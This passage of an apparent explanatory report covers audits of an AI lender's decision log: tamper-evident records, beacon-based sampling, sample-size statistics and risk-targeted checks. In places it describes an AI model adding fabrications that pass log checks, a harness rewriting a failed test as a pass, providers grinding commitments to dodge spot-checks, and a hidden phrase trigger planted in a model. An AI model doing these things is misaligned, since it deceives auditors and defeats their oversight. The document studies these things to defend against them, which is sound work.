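The comparison could also be fooled by repeated sentences. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the matching rules and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. No newly written text passed, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence did, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the outside log. A stricter rule that let each outside entry match only one entry in the record stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

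In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass, both in its own record and in what it told the model, so the log of messages also contained the lie. The researchers caught it from the log of programs, which showed that the test had failed. For the lender, an outside record likewise proves only what its writer could observe. A credit bureau can confirm that a credit check took place, but not that a clerk typed the applicant's income correctly.

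Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The failure of the hash chain also applies to loan decisions, because it doesn't depend on the task. The detection rates don't carry over, because they come from coding agents on tasks of up to seven minutes.

### Receipts and outside records

The lender could give every applicant a signed receipt when they apply, with an application number and a promise that a record with that number will be in the log by a certain date. Certificate Transparency uses a similar promise. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and anyone holding it can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that the log's operator broke the promise.

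The lender has to issue the receipt before it knows its decision, or it could withhold receipts from people it wants to leave out of the log. An applicant who later asks for proof gets their record, its salt and the 640-byte inclusion proof, and must check them against the same root that the auditor holds. Otherwise, the lender could show the applicant one version of the log and the auditor another, which is called a split view.

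Only a few applicants need to check for the lender to be caught dropping records. Suppose the lender drops 6,000 records and one applicant in 1,000 asks for proof. If the people whose records it drops are as likely to ask as anyone else, the probability that none of them asks is 0.999^6000, or about 0.25%. The lender could best avoid detection by dropping the records of people unlikely to ask, such as those who have moved abroad.

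A log kept by an outside organisation doesn't depend on applicants making an effort. In Racioppi's *Mandato* (2026), an AI agent's tool calls must all go through a gateway that logs them, and the tools reject calls from anywhere else. Racioppi has not yet published measurements. He acknowledges that whoever operates the gateway could still delete entries before fixing them with an outside timestamp, so the gateway helps an auditor only if the lender doesn't run it.

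Figuera proposes that the services an agent calls should sign receipts themselves, encrypt them so that only the agent's owner can read them, and publish them in a public log. Each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 467 bytes to store. But no service had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it, and services have little reason to. The lender's auditor can use the credit bureau's list instead of waiting for such a scheme.

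When the auditor matches that list with the lender's log, each reference number should count only once:

| Reference number | Bureau's list | Lender's log | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once | Once | The records match |
| B | Once | Missing | The lender left out a decision |
| C | Once | Twice | The lender reused a genuine number for an invented decision |
| D | Missing | Once | The lender invented a decision or skipped the credit check |

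Some mismatches will have innocent explanations. An applicant may withdraw after the credit check, or the lender may request the same report twice after a network fault. The lender and the auditor should agree on these exceptions before they compare the lists. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, 37 of 115 genuine records were still flagged under the exceptions they named beforehand. After they read the records and extended the exceptions, only one was still flagged. An auditor who let the lender add exceptions after the comparison could excuse real omissions.

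Receipts and the bureau's list can each catch some omissions that the other misses. If the lender denies someone without requesting a credit report, the bureau has no entry, but the applicant has a receipt. If the applicant loses the receipt or never checks, the bureau's list may still reveal the omission. Neither helps if the lender turns someone away before issuing a receipt or requesting a report.

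## Drawing the sample so that neither side can steer it

Once the lender can no longer change its log, someone has to choose which 300 of the 1,048,576 records the auditor will examine. The auditor can draw conclusions about the whole log only if every record is equally likely to be chosen and the lender can't know the choice in advance.

The lender first fixes the log. A source that neither side controls then produces a random value, and a rule that both sides agreed on beforehand turns that value into a list of records. Cryptographers call this method commit-then-sample. If the random value came first, the lender could work out which 300 positions the rule would pick and put clean records there before fixing the log. If the rule were chosen last, whoever chose it could try several and keep the one that gave the most convenient sample.

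### When one side makes the draw

If the lender draws the sample in private, nobody else knows whether it drew once or fifty times. If 1% of the records are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing all of them. A lender that keeps drawing will get a clean sample after about 20 tries on average.

If the auditor instead picks its own random numbers after the lender has fixed the log, it has no reason to doubt the sample, but other people might. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, point out that outsiders must then trust the auditor not to collude or make a mistake. A friendly auditor could tell the lender its choices before the lender fixes the log, and a hostile one could pick files it already suspects and present them as a random selection. One aim of *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project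 of the US standards agency NIST, is to stop auditors from biasing selections "(or being accused of it)".

Another method is to compute the sample from the Merkle root. The lender can steer this sample because it chooses what goes into the root, even though a hash looks random and anyone can repeat the calculation. Suppose the auditor divides the root by 8 and examines the record whose number is the remainder. In the eight-record example, the root was 90, so the remainder is 2 and the auditor examines r2. If r2 is bad, the lender can give r5 a new salt before it publishes the root. Say this changes r5's leaf hash from 50 to 71. The root becomes 16, the remainder is 0, and the auditor examines r0 instead, although the lender hasn't altered any decision.

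Publishing a root every evening doesn't prevent this, because no earlier root covers the quarter's last record, and the lender can keep changing that record's salt until the draw is favourable. This is called grinding, and each attempt takes only 21 hashes.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how quickly grinding succeeds in a related setting, where the provider proves randomly chosen parts of one language-model run. They fabricated an intermediate result in a run of GPT-2, a small model, which invalidated two of the 25 parts that could be sampled. A sample of ten parts should have caught this 65% of the time. But the sample depended only on the provider's own commitment, so a cheating provider could keep changing the commitment and checking the new sample until it missed both invalid parts. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The provider needed three attempts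 on average. The worst of 200 trials needed 16, which took a fifth of a second.

Lim and Yong also tried fixing the commitment first, then drawing the sample using 2,000 different outside values. The fabrication went undetected 34% of the time, close to the 35% expected from a single fair draw.

### Lotteries, dice and beacons

The IETF, which develops internet standards, faced the same problem in choosing the ten voting members of its nominations committee from about 100 volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004, RFC 3797) describes the solution. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers, the future lottery draws they will use and the exact formula for turning the winning numbers into names. After the lotteries, anyone can rerun the formula to check the result.

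Eastlake insists that the numbering stay the same once the list is public, because removing one name could change every selection. The lender's log needs the same rule. If the two sides disagree about whether a withdrawn application counts as a decision, the entry should keep its position while they settle the question.

Risk-limiting election audits, which check a random sample of ballots against the reported result, also fix the list of ballots before the draw. In Colorado, counties counted ballots until 14 November 2025, according to the Colorado Department of State. The department's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes how officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting three days later. The dice gave a 20-digit seed, which software used to select the ballots to check. In *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*,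 Homan (2026) reports a similar event at which twenty participants each rolled one die.

Dice work well when the public can watch. For a lender with an audit every quarter, a randomness beacon is more practical. This is a public service that issues random values on a schedule. Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness*, set out four things that a user may want to verify:

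- The beacon followed its stated procedure.
- The value is random even if someone tried to influence it.
- Nobody could predict the value before its scheduled time.
- Everyone gets the same value for that time.

The last of these caused trouble in Takoma Park, which used financial data to audit its 2009 election, because the independent auditor obtained slightly different prices. Such differences may be harmless, but when several versions of the data look plausible, a dishonest operator can choose the one that produces the sample it prefers. Eastlake also advises against stock prices because trading suspensions, mergers and share splits can make it unclear which number to use.

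NIST runs a beacon, but its users have to trust a single agency. The drand network divides the job among many computers, called nodes, and its quicknet service issues a value every three seconds, according to drand's *quicknet is live* (2023). More than half of the nodes must cooperate to produce each value. drand's *Security Model* explains that an attacker who controls too few nodes to produce a value can't predict future ones. An attacker with enough nodes could predict every value but still couldn't change any. Prediction alone would defeat the audit, because a lender that knew the value in advance could keep changing its last salt until the sample came out clean, and only then commit to the log.

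### How NoCherry draws a sample

Karamuk and colleagues built a protocol called NoCherry around the drand beacon. They designed it mainly for private AI benchmarks, whose owners want to show that their test questions are sound without publishing them all. The lender would use it like this:

1. The lender hashes each record, then hashes the result again with a fresh salt. It signs the list of salted hashes, together with the sampling rate, a name for the audit and the number of the current beacon round.
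2. It sends the signed list to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records when the list arrived and rejects it if it came too late. The servers never see the unopened records.
3. The beacon issues the value for the second round after the one in the list. Each server combines this value with the hash of the signed list to work out which records to select.
4. Each server returns a signed receipt that contains the list, its arrival time, the beacon value and the selection.
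5. The lender reveals the selected records and their salts.
6. Anyone with the receipts and the revealed records can check the signatures, the beacon value and the arrival time, recompute the selection, and confirm that each record matches its hash. This works offline, even after the servers have shut down.

Suppose the beacon issues values at 9:00:00, 9:00:03 and 9:00:06. If the lender signs its list at 9:00:01, the value from 9:00:06 determines the sample, and a server accepts the list only if it arrives before 9:00:05. The one-second gap between that deadline and the 9:00:06 value allows for inaccurate clocks.

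The lender has to name the round because the servers don't communicate with one another. If each server used the first beacon value after the list arrived, one could receive the list just before a new value and another just after it, and they could select different records. Karamuk and colleagues tested this by spreading the list's arrival at three servers over 1.5 seconds. Without a named round, the servers disagreed in 30 of 60 trials. When the list named the round, all 807 submissions that the servers accepted across the experiments used the right round. The servers ran on a local test network, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary internet delays would make a list late.

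The full list would be 70 megabytes at 67 bytes per record, and the lender might have only two seconds to get it to every server. Registering the 32-byte Merkle root would be much easier, but Karamuk and colleagues leave a Merkle version for future work.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, already combine a beacon value with a root in their design for checking that a contractor trained a model as agreed, although their main prototype used local random numbers instead of a beacon. The lender and the auditor could agree on a rule of this kind:

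seed = H(beacon value, Merkle root)

position k = first 20 bits of H(seed, k)

They would compute this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until they had 300 different positions. Twenty bits have 1,048,576 possible values, one for each record, so every record has the same chance of being drawn. If the log had 1,000,000 records, 48,576 values would be left over. The rule should be to discard those and draw again, because wrapping them round to the start of the log would give the first 48,576 records twice the chance of the others.

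### What the draw still depends on

With NoCherry, the auditor doesn't have to trust the lender to draw the sample fairly, and outsiders don't have to trust the auditor. The draw relies on secure hashes and signatures. It also assumes that any colluding beacon nodes are too few to predict the beacon's values, and that at least one of the servers the auditor requires reports the arrival time honestly.

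A dishonest server could accept a list after the beacon value is public and backdate the receipt, and nobody could detect this from the receipt alone. The auditor should therefore name the servers in advance and demand a receipt from each, so that the lender would have to corrupt them all. An auditor that runs one of the servers doesn't need to trust the others, but outsiders still have to trust at least one.

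NoCherry can't sample a decision that the lender left out of its list, so the auditor still needs the credit bureau's list. The protocol also can't force the lender to reveal a record, and a signing key doesn't show who owns it, so the audit contract should identify the lender's key and set a deadline for producing the selected records.

### Secretly drawing more than once

Even with a beacon, the lender could generate several samples and choose among them. It could register five versions of the same log that differ only in one salt. All five would use the same beacon value, but each has a different hash and so gets a different sample. The lender could then show the auditor the version with the sample it likes best and hide the other four.

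Karamuk and colleagues calculate how extra draws help the lender, using 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. A single draw misses all ten bad records with probability 0.35. With five draws to choose from, the lender is caught only if every sample contains a bad record. The probability of that is about 0.65^5, or 0.12, so the lender escapes detection with probability 0.88. If 50 records are bad, five draws raise its chance of escape only from 0.0045 to 0.022. For the lender's own log, with 1% of records bad and a sample of 300, five draws would raise the chance from about 5% to 22%.

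Secret draws also make penalties a weaker deterrent. An auditor who samples 10% of a log has a 10% chance of finding a single bad record. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that deterring a lender that cares only about its expected profit would then take a penalty of at least nine times what it gains by cheating. With five secret draws, the auditor finds the record only if it appears in all five samples, a chance of 1 in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

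The main defence is to allow only one commitment per name. Before the draw, the auditor and the lender agree on the lender's key and a name such as "loan decisions, second quarter". An honest server will not register a second version under that name. The auditor requires receipts for the same version from all the named servers, so at most one version can pass if at least one server is honest. If the lender sends different versions to different honest servers, no version gets a full set of receipts.

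The lender could still try to abandon a bad draw. The beacon value is public, so the lender knows its sample before the auditor has seen a receipt. It could claim that one server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable because 14 of 140 trials in Karamuk and colleagues' tests failed to complete at all three servers, even with the more reliable of two methods for choosing the round. Those tests included artificial delays.

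The auditor should therefore ask every named server what it holds under the agreed name. If any server has a version signed by the lender, the lender must complete the audit with that version or fail. The lender may start again only if every server answers and none has a version. However, a fault at one server can make an honest lender fail. Agreeing on a later beacon round would reduce this risk by giving the list more time to arrive.

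These rules don't help if the auditor accepts any name or key that the lender offers afterwards. The lender also shouldn't be able to choose the beacon round afterwards. Lim and Yong warn that a provider that can choose among past rounds can grind as well as one with several commitments.

### Drawing in stages

The auditor might want to examine some records each month instead of waiting for the quarter to end. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found a weakness in this approach while designing spot-checks of AI training runs. If the total number of checks is fixed and the auditor reveals the selections in stages, the audited party can count them and will know after the last one that the remaining records won't be checked.

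If the auditor had announced all 300 selections by the end of May, the lender could do as it liked in June, knowing that no more records would be checked. The simplest remedy is to draw the whole sample once, after the quarter ends. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each item independently with the same probability instead. If every loan record had a 1 in 3,495 chance, the auditor would get about 300 records, usually between 265 and 335, and the lender could not use the selections in April and May to predict those in June.

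### When the lender doesn't open a record

Even after a fair draw, the lender might refuse to open a selected record or say it has lost the file. Suppose the sample contains four bad records and the lender says a storage fault destroyed those four. If the auditor leaves them out, the sample shrinks to 296 clean records with no failures. If the auditor draws four replacements, they will probably be clean too, because 99% of the log is clean.

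Karamuk and colleagues therefore recommend counting every record the lender doesn't open as a failure, as auditing standards do when an auditor can't examine a selected item. The lender then has four failures in 300, or 1.3%, whether or not it opens the failing records. In Eastlake's procedure, by contrast, the organisers skip to the next name if a volunteer is ineligible or declines to serve. Skipping is harmless there because the aim is to fill ten seats, but if an auditor skipped unopened records, the lender could remove its own failures from the count.

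The rule also differs from Zhao's treatment of the email whose approval log the firm had lost. Zhao classed that case as undecidable, which suits a claim about every action. When the claim is about a failure rate, the auditor can count the missing records as failures. If the evidence still supports the claim, the losses don't affect the verdict. The auditor should still report missing records separately from bad decisions, because a lost file doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

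## How many records to check

A random sample of 300 records will probably expose a lender that breaks its limits in 1% of decisions. If the lender breaks them in 0.01% of decisions, or about 105 records in the quarter, a sample of that size will miss them all 97% of the time. The auditor therefore has to decide how rare a failure it wants to catch before choosing a sample size.

### The chance of finding a failure

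Suppose r2 and r5 are bad in the eight-record log, and the auditor draws three records at random. There are 56 ways to choose three records from eight, and 20 of those contain only clean records. The auditor therefore has a 20/56, or 36%, chance of missing both bad records and a 64% chance of finding at least one.

For a log of n records, k of them bad, and a sample of m, the detection probability is:

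P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m records from n. Calculating one draw at a time gives the same answer. The first record is clean with probability 6/8. If it is clean, the second is clean with probability 5/7, and if both are clean, the third is clean with probability 4/6. Multiplying these gives 36%. The probabilities fall because each clean record drawn leaves a smaller share of clean records.

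In the lender's log they hardly fall at all. If 1% of its records are bad, 299 clean draws lower the chance that the next record is clean by about 0.0003 percentage points. The auditor can treat every draw as having the same failure rate p, which gives a simpler formula:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 1% and m = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or 95.1%. The approximation is poor for tiny logs, and for the eight-record example it gives 58% instead of the correct 64%.

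If the lender's auditor selects each record independently, with a 1 in 3,495 chance, the result is almost the same, 95.0%. The two methods can differ more in a small log. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a log has 100 records, half of them bad, and the sampling rate is 1%. Drawing exactly one record finds a bad one half the time, but independent selection does so only 39.5% of the time, mainly because it often selects no records.

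To find the sample size for a chosen detection probability, solve the simpler formula for m:

m = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of records fail, checking 299 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A 90% chance takes 230 records, and a 99% chance takes 459.

### Why the size of the log hardly matters

The simpler formula doesn't contain n. For a 1% failure rate and 95% detection, the exact formula gives a sample of 258 records for a log of 1,000, 294 for a log of 10,000 and 299 for the lender's log. A log of a billion records would also need 299, because each draw has a 1% chance of finding a failure however large the log is.

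Bank examiners already work this way. The FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, sets sample sizes for checking lenders' mortgage registers against the loan files (FFIEC, 2017). A register with 501 to 100,000 entries gets a sample of 79, and anything larger gets 159, including a register of 500,000 in one worked example. For these largest registers, examiners first check 61 of the 159 and stop if no data field has two or more errors. Otherwise they check the rest, and if a field has four or more errors, the lender must correct it throughout the register. Samples this small are meant to detect widespread errors. If 5% of the entries in a field were wrong, examiners would have an 18% chance of seeing fewer than two errors in the first 61.

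The log's size does matter if the number of bad records stays fixed, because ten bad records are much rarer in a million than in a thousand. These are the samples that the lender's auditor needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

| Bad records in the log | Failure rate | Records to check | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,486 | 1% | 299 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.095% | 3,136 | 0.3% |
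| 100 | 0.0095% | 30,946 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.00095% | 271,440 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.000095% | 996,148 | 95% |

At first, the sample grows tenfold when failures become ten times rarer. The last rows break this pattern because the sample becomes a large share of the log. The simpler formula ignores this because it assumes the auditor puts each record back before drawing the next. For a single bad record, it gives 3.1 million checks, three times the size of the log.

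When failures are rare, it is easier to work with f, the share of the log that the auditor checks. Each bad record escapes with probability 1 − f, so all k bad records escape with probability about (1 − f)^k. With one bad record, the detection probability is f. Xia and colleagues get the same result for a training run of 200 steps, where a 95% chance of catching a single bad step takes 190 checks. If 20 steps are bad, 27 checks give the same chance of catching at least one.

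Being certain of finding a bad record requires a much larger sample. Xia and colleagues point out that a uniform sample is sure to contain a bad item only once it has n − k + 1 items, one more than the number of clean ones. For the lender with 10,486 bad records, that means checking 1,038,091 records. An auditor looking for a few failures needs another approach, such as searching first where failures are most likely.

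### What a clean sample allows the auditor to conclude

In practice the auditor doesn't know the failure rate. It has m clean records and wants to know how high the rate could still be. It can look for the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This is the 95% upper confidence limit. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2018), an industrial standard for samples with no failures, tabulates the exact values. For 300 clean items the limit is 0.994%, and for 1,000 it is 0.299%.

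So 300 clean records are just enough to support the lender's claim that fewer than 1% of its decisions broke the limits. After 3,000 clean records, the auditor could report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The log could still contain up to about 1,045 bad decisions.

A clean sample of 3,000 does not show that the lender made no bad decisions. If the log held 100 of them, a sample that size would still come out clean 75% of the time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, warns examiners about this in its handbook *Sampling Methodologies* (2020). An examiner who finds no exceptions can conclude that the exception rate is below a tolerance chosen beforehand, but must accept that it could be as high as that tolerance. Under the handbook, examiners may not draw any such conclusion from a sample they picked by judgment.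 If the auditor chose 3,000 files because they looked suspicious, the rule of three would not apply to them.

As ASTM explains, the 95% describes how often the method works over many repeated samples. It isn't the chance that this lender is below 0.1%. An auditor that always reports its limits this way will set them too low at most one time in 20.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence about any one group of applicants than about the whole log. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. The limit for a subgroup depends on how many of its members were in the trial. If only 150 of the 3,000 sampled loan applicants were over 65, the limit for that group would be 2%, twenty times the limit for the whole log.

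### When the sample contains failures

With x failures in m records, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would turn up only 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves

C(m, 0)(1 − p)^m + C(m, 1)p(1 − p)^(m − 1) + … + C(m, x)p^x(1 − p)^(m − x) = 0.05

This is the Clopper-Pearson limit. If x is zero, only the first term remains, which is the formula for a clean sample. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would occur only 5% of the time. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives an example in which four of 20 items from a production line are defective. The observed rate is 20%, and the limits are 7.1% and 40.1%.

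The claim was that the failure rate is below 1%. Four failures in the lender's sample of 300 give an observed rate of 1.3%, with confidence limits of 0.46% and 3.0%, so the sample neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Even one failure would put the upper limit at 1.57%, too high to support the claim, and the auditor would need seven failures to contradict it at the same confidence.

This makes a sample of 300 risky for an honest lender. If its true failure rate is 0.3%, well within the claim, it has only a 41% chance of a clean sample. The auditor can accept one failure by checking 473 records, or two by checking 628. The 628-record sample would give the same lender a 71% chance of passing, while a lender with a 1% failure rate would still pass no more than 5% of the time.

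The two sides must agree on the sampling plan before any records are drawn. Suppose the auditor finds one failure in 299 records, extends the sample to 473, finds no more failures and accepts the claim. Either sample size is valid on its own, but a lender with a 1% failure rate now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. FFIEC's procedure also has two stages, but it sets the thresholds for both in advance.

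### When the reviewer misses failures

All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad record it checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on medical trials, recommends asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever the study reports no adverse events.

If a reviewer has sensitivity s, the probability of spotting a bad record when shown one, they find a failure on each draw with probability sp instead of p. The sample therefore has to grow by a factor of about 1/s. At a 1% failure rate, a reviewer with 90% sensitivity needs 332 records instead of 299. The human readers in Dai and colleagues' experiment flagged only 37% of the altered records, and a loan reviewer with that sensitivity would need 809.

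A check that misses most failures can still work if it is easy to repeat and failures are common. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for companies that sell access to language models. The auditor poses as a customer, then asks the company to prove how far its answer departed from the output of the model it advertises. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the cheating, each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The auditor then needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching the company, whether the service handles thousands of requests a day or billions. In the paper's experiments, the test caught more than 40% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but as few as 1.3% of answers from the advertised model run at lower numerical precision.

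The 1/s rule has limits. If the log contains one bad record and the reviewer has 90% sensitivity, even checking every record gives only a 90% chance of finding it.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every bad record, but real reviewers have blind spots. A reviewer who checks the lending limits against the logged income will never notice that a clerk mistyped the income, as happened with application 48,213. An average sensitivity of 90% could mean that the reviewer always catches nine kinds of failure and never catches the tenth. Checking more records won't reveal the tenth kind, so the auditor should measure sensitivity separately for each kind, for example by planting known failures among the records under review.

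### When the reviewer flags good records

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Take a failure rate of 0.01%, a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a sample of 30,000 records:

- about three are bad, and the reviewer flags 2.7 of them on average;
- about 29,997 are good, and the reviewer flags 300 of them.

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. With the same reviewer and a failure rate of 1%, nearly half would be.

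The auditor can't count every flag as a failure. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a lender with no bad records would have a 95% chance of at least one flag in a sample of 300, and would then fail a test that required a clean sample. ASTM's formulas allow for false alarms, but the standard says that almost all of its applications need a false-alarm rate of zero. At 1%, its formula for 300 unflagged records gives a meaningless upper limit, slightly below zero.

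A second reviewer can check just the flagged records. If both reviewers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, about 2.4 real failures and three false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining flags are real. But the combined sensitivity falls to 81%, and two reviewers who misread the lending limits in the same way would confirm each other's mistakes. FFIEC's examiners instead let the lender explain a discrepancy before they count it as an error. They also ignore some trivial discrepancies, such as a difference of up to $1,000 in the loan amount.

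Another remedy is to tolerate a few flags. Guo and colleagues propose testing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the company only if at least four are flagged. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an honest company would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. They extrapolated that false-alarm rate from tests of only thousands of requests, which produced no false alarms. A company that cheats on 10% of requests would fail on about 35% of days if the test catches 1% of the cheating in the requests it checks.

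### Adding up repeated audits

A 35% chance of detection is low for one day, but the chance grows with repeated audits. If the daily audits are independent, the company has about a two in a million chance of avoiding detection for 30 days in a row. In general, t independent audits that each have detection probability P find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − P)^t.

The lender's auditor could spread its work over a year. If 1% of decisions are bad, checking 75 records from each quarter's log gives a 53% chance of finding a failure each time. Over four quarters the chance is 95%, the same as for one sample of 300. The auditor must draw a fresh, unpredictable sample each quarter. Repeating the audit with the same reviewer doesn't help find failures that the reviewer can't recognize.

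The audits must also cover the same system. ASTM's limits for an ongoing process hold only while it "remains in statistical control", meaning its failure rate stays stable. Suppose the lender replaces version 3.1 of its model with version 3.2 after the third quarter, and all four samples are clean. The auditor has 225 clean records for the old version, which put its failure rate below 1.3%, but only 75 for the new one, whose failure rate could be as high as 3.9%.

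The 300 pooled records still show that the average failure rate over the four quarters was below 1%, at the same confidence level as before. But an applicant next year will face version 3.2, and the auditor can't use the first 225 records to judge that version without other evidence that the two versions behave alike. If a lender updates its model every month, the auditor would need about 300 clean records a month, instead of 300 a year, to keep the 1% limit for every version.

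## Finding failures too rare for a uniform sample

A few hundred random records are enough to test a 1% limit on bad decisions. But if the log holds only 100 bad decisions, even 3,000 random records will probably include none of them. This can be a bigger problem with software faults than with deliberate cheating. A lender that cheats for profit usually has to cheat often to earn much, and a large enough penalty can deter it even when the auditor would probably miss the cheating. A software fault can be rare and still do serious harm, and a penalty doesn't make the sample more likely to include it.

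### What it takes to deter cheating

Suppose the lender secretly uses an unapproved model for some applications and earns an extra $40 on each. The auditor checks 300 random records, and the lender pays a penalty if any of them came from the wrong model. A lender that cares only about its expected profit will stay honest if:

detection probability × penalty > gain

At a detection probability of 10%, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Karamuk and colleagues' figure of nine times applies if the lender also has to give back what it gained. With a penalty of $500,000, the lender faces these choices:

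| Decisions by the unapproved model | Gain | Detection probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 0.03% | $143 |
| 100 | $4,000 | 2.8% | $14,100 |
| 10,486 | $419,000 | 95.1% | $475,000 |
| 1,048,576 | $41.9 million | 100% | $500,000 |

The penalty makes it unprofitable to switch models for 100 decisions, even though the auditor would miss this 97% of the time. But it doesn't deter the lender from switching models for every decision. The auditor would certainly notice, but the lender would pay $500,000 and gain $41.9 million, so the penalty has to grow with the gain.

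The table assumes that the auditor recognises every answer from the wrong model. If the auditor's test caught only 1% of them, roughly the worst-case rate for Guo and colleagues' test, the expected penalty for switching 10,486 decisions would fall to about $15,000, and cheating would be very profitable.

Penalizing a lender for a single bad record is also fair only if an honest lender can avoid such records altogether. It is reasonable to expect lenders to avoid all answers from an unapproved model, but less reasonable to expect them never to breach the lending limits, since even a careful lender may do so occasionally.

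### Failures that nobody profits from

Now suppose a software fault makes the system read a blank "years employed" field as zero, and the model wrongly denies 100 people whom the lending limits protect. The lender gains nothing from this and may not know about it. The threat of a penalty might persuade it to test its software more carefully, but if testing misses the fault, the threat doesn't make the 100 bad records any easier to find.

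Failures caused by a hidden trigger can be even rarer. An employee might train the model to approve any loan application that contains a certain phrase, then use the phrase three times a year. If the loans are large, three are enough to make the fraud worthwhile.

Testing self-driving cars runs into the same limit. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the rule of three calls for 300 million miles without a death just to show that the cars are no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test-driving alone couldn't provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

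The lender's auditor has an advantage over a test driver because the log already exists, so the auditor can look first where failures are most likely.

### Checking the riskiest records first

Suppose a risk score marks 1% of the log, or 10,486 records, and 80 of the 100 bad records are among them. The result of 3,000 checks then depends on where the auditor makes them:

| Where the auditor checks 3,000 records | Bad records there | Average number found | Chance of finding at least one |
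|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 100 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Marked 1% | 80 | 23 | Almost 100% |
| Other 99% | 20 | 0.06 | 6% |

With the score, the auditor finds about 23 bad records instead of probably none. The auditor is still unlikely to find any of the 20 bad records outside the marked part, even with another 3,000 checks there.

To estimate how many bad records the whole log holds, the auditor can't simply add up the failures, because it checked the marked records far more heavily. It has to divide each failure by the probability of selecting that record:

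estimated total = sum of 1/(selection probability) over all failures found

The inverse-probability-weighted estimate counts each failure as one divided by its record's chance of selection. With 3,000 checks in each part, a marked record has a 28.6% chance of selection, so each marked failure counts as 3.5. An unmarked record has a 0.289% chance, so each unmarked failure counts as 346. If the auditor finds 23 failures in the marked part and none in the unmarked part, it estimates a total of 80. If it also finds one in the unmarked part, the estimate rises to 426.

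The estimates average out at the correct total of 100 over many repeated audits. In about 94% of audits, though, the auditor finds no failures in the unmarked part, so the estimate is around 80 and includes only failures from the marked part. The score makes the auditor much better at finding failures, but many more could remain undetected, so the auditor should also report an upper limit. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean records from the unmarked part are compatible with more than 1,000 bad records there.

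Finding bad records and estimating their number require different samples. With 6,000 checks spread evenly over the log, the estimated number of bad records has a standard error of 132, which is more than the actual number. Splitting the checks equally between the marked part and the rest lowers the standard error to 84. The most precise split, with about 1,000 checks in the marked part and 5,000 outside it, lowers it to 70. An auditor who mainly wants to find wrongly denied applicants should put nearly all the checks in the marked part.

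The auditor can learn a risk score from failures it has already seen. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models that get nearly every question in a test right. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or ten failures in a million queries, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%. The method runs the model on a small number of inputs, raises the selection probability for the kinds that tend to fail, and repeats. It then weights the results to estimate the overall error rate. The approach relies on failures clustering in recognisable kinds of input, so the auditor could not use it to learn a risk score for a fault that affects unrelated applicants.

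Screening can also limit how many people read private data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether conversations with the chatbot Claude could disempower its users, started with 1,499,397 interactions from one week in December 2025. Automated classifiers selected 110,233 (7.35%) for closer examination, and no person reviewed the raw conversations. Researchers can learn what any such screen missed only by also examining a random sample of what it rejected.

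In the lender's case, the auditor can't read the records to score them, so the lender would have to score every record and prove that it did so correctly. The scoring is simple enough to prove over a whole log.

### Why some checks must stay random

A lender that knows how the score works can confine its cheating to decisions the score won't mark. Suppose the score marks only approved loans with repayments close to 40% of income. The lender could then deny 50,000 people whom its limits protect, and an auditor who checked only marked records would have no chance of detecting it. Weighting can't correct for this, because a record with no chance of selection never contributes to the estimate.

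The auditor should therefore use some of its checks on records picked at random from the rest of the log. The lender can't avoid these checks by studying the score. They will rarely catch any of 20 accidental failures, but 3,000 random checks will probably expose a lender that hides a thousand bad records there.

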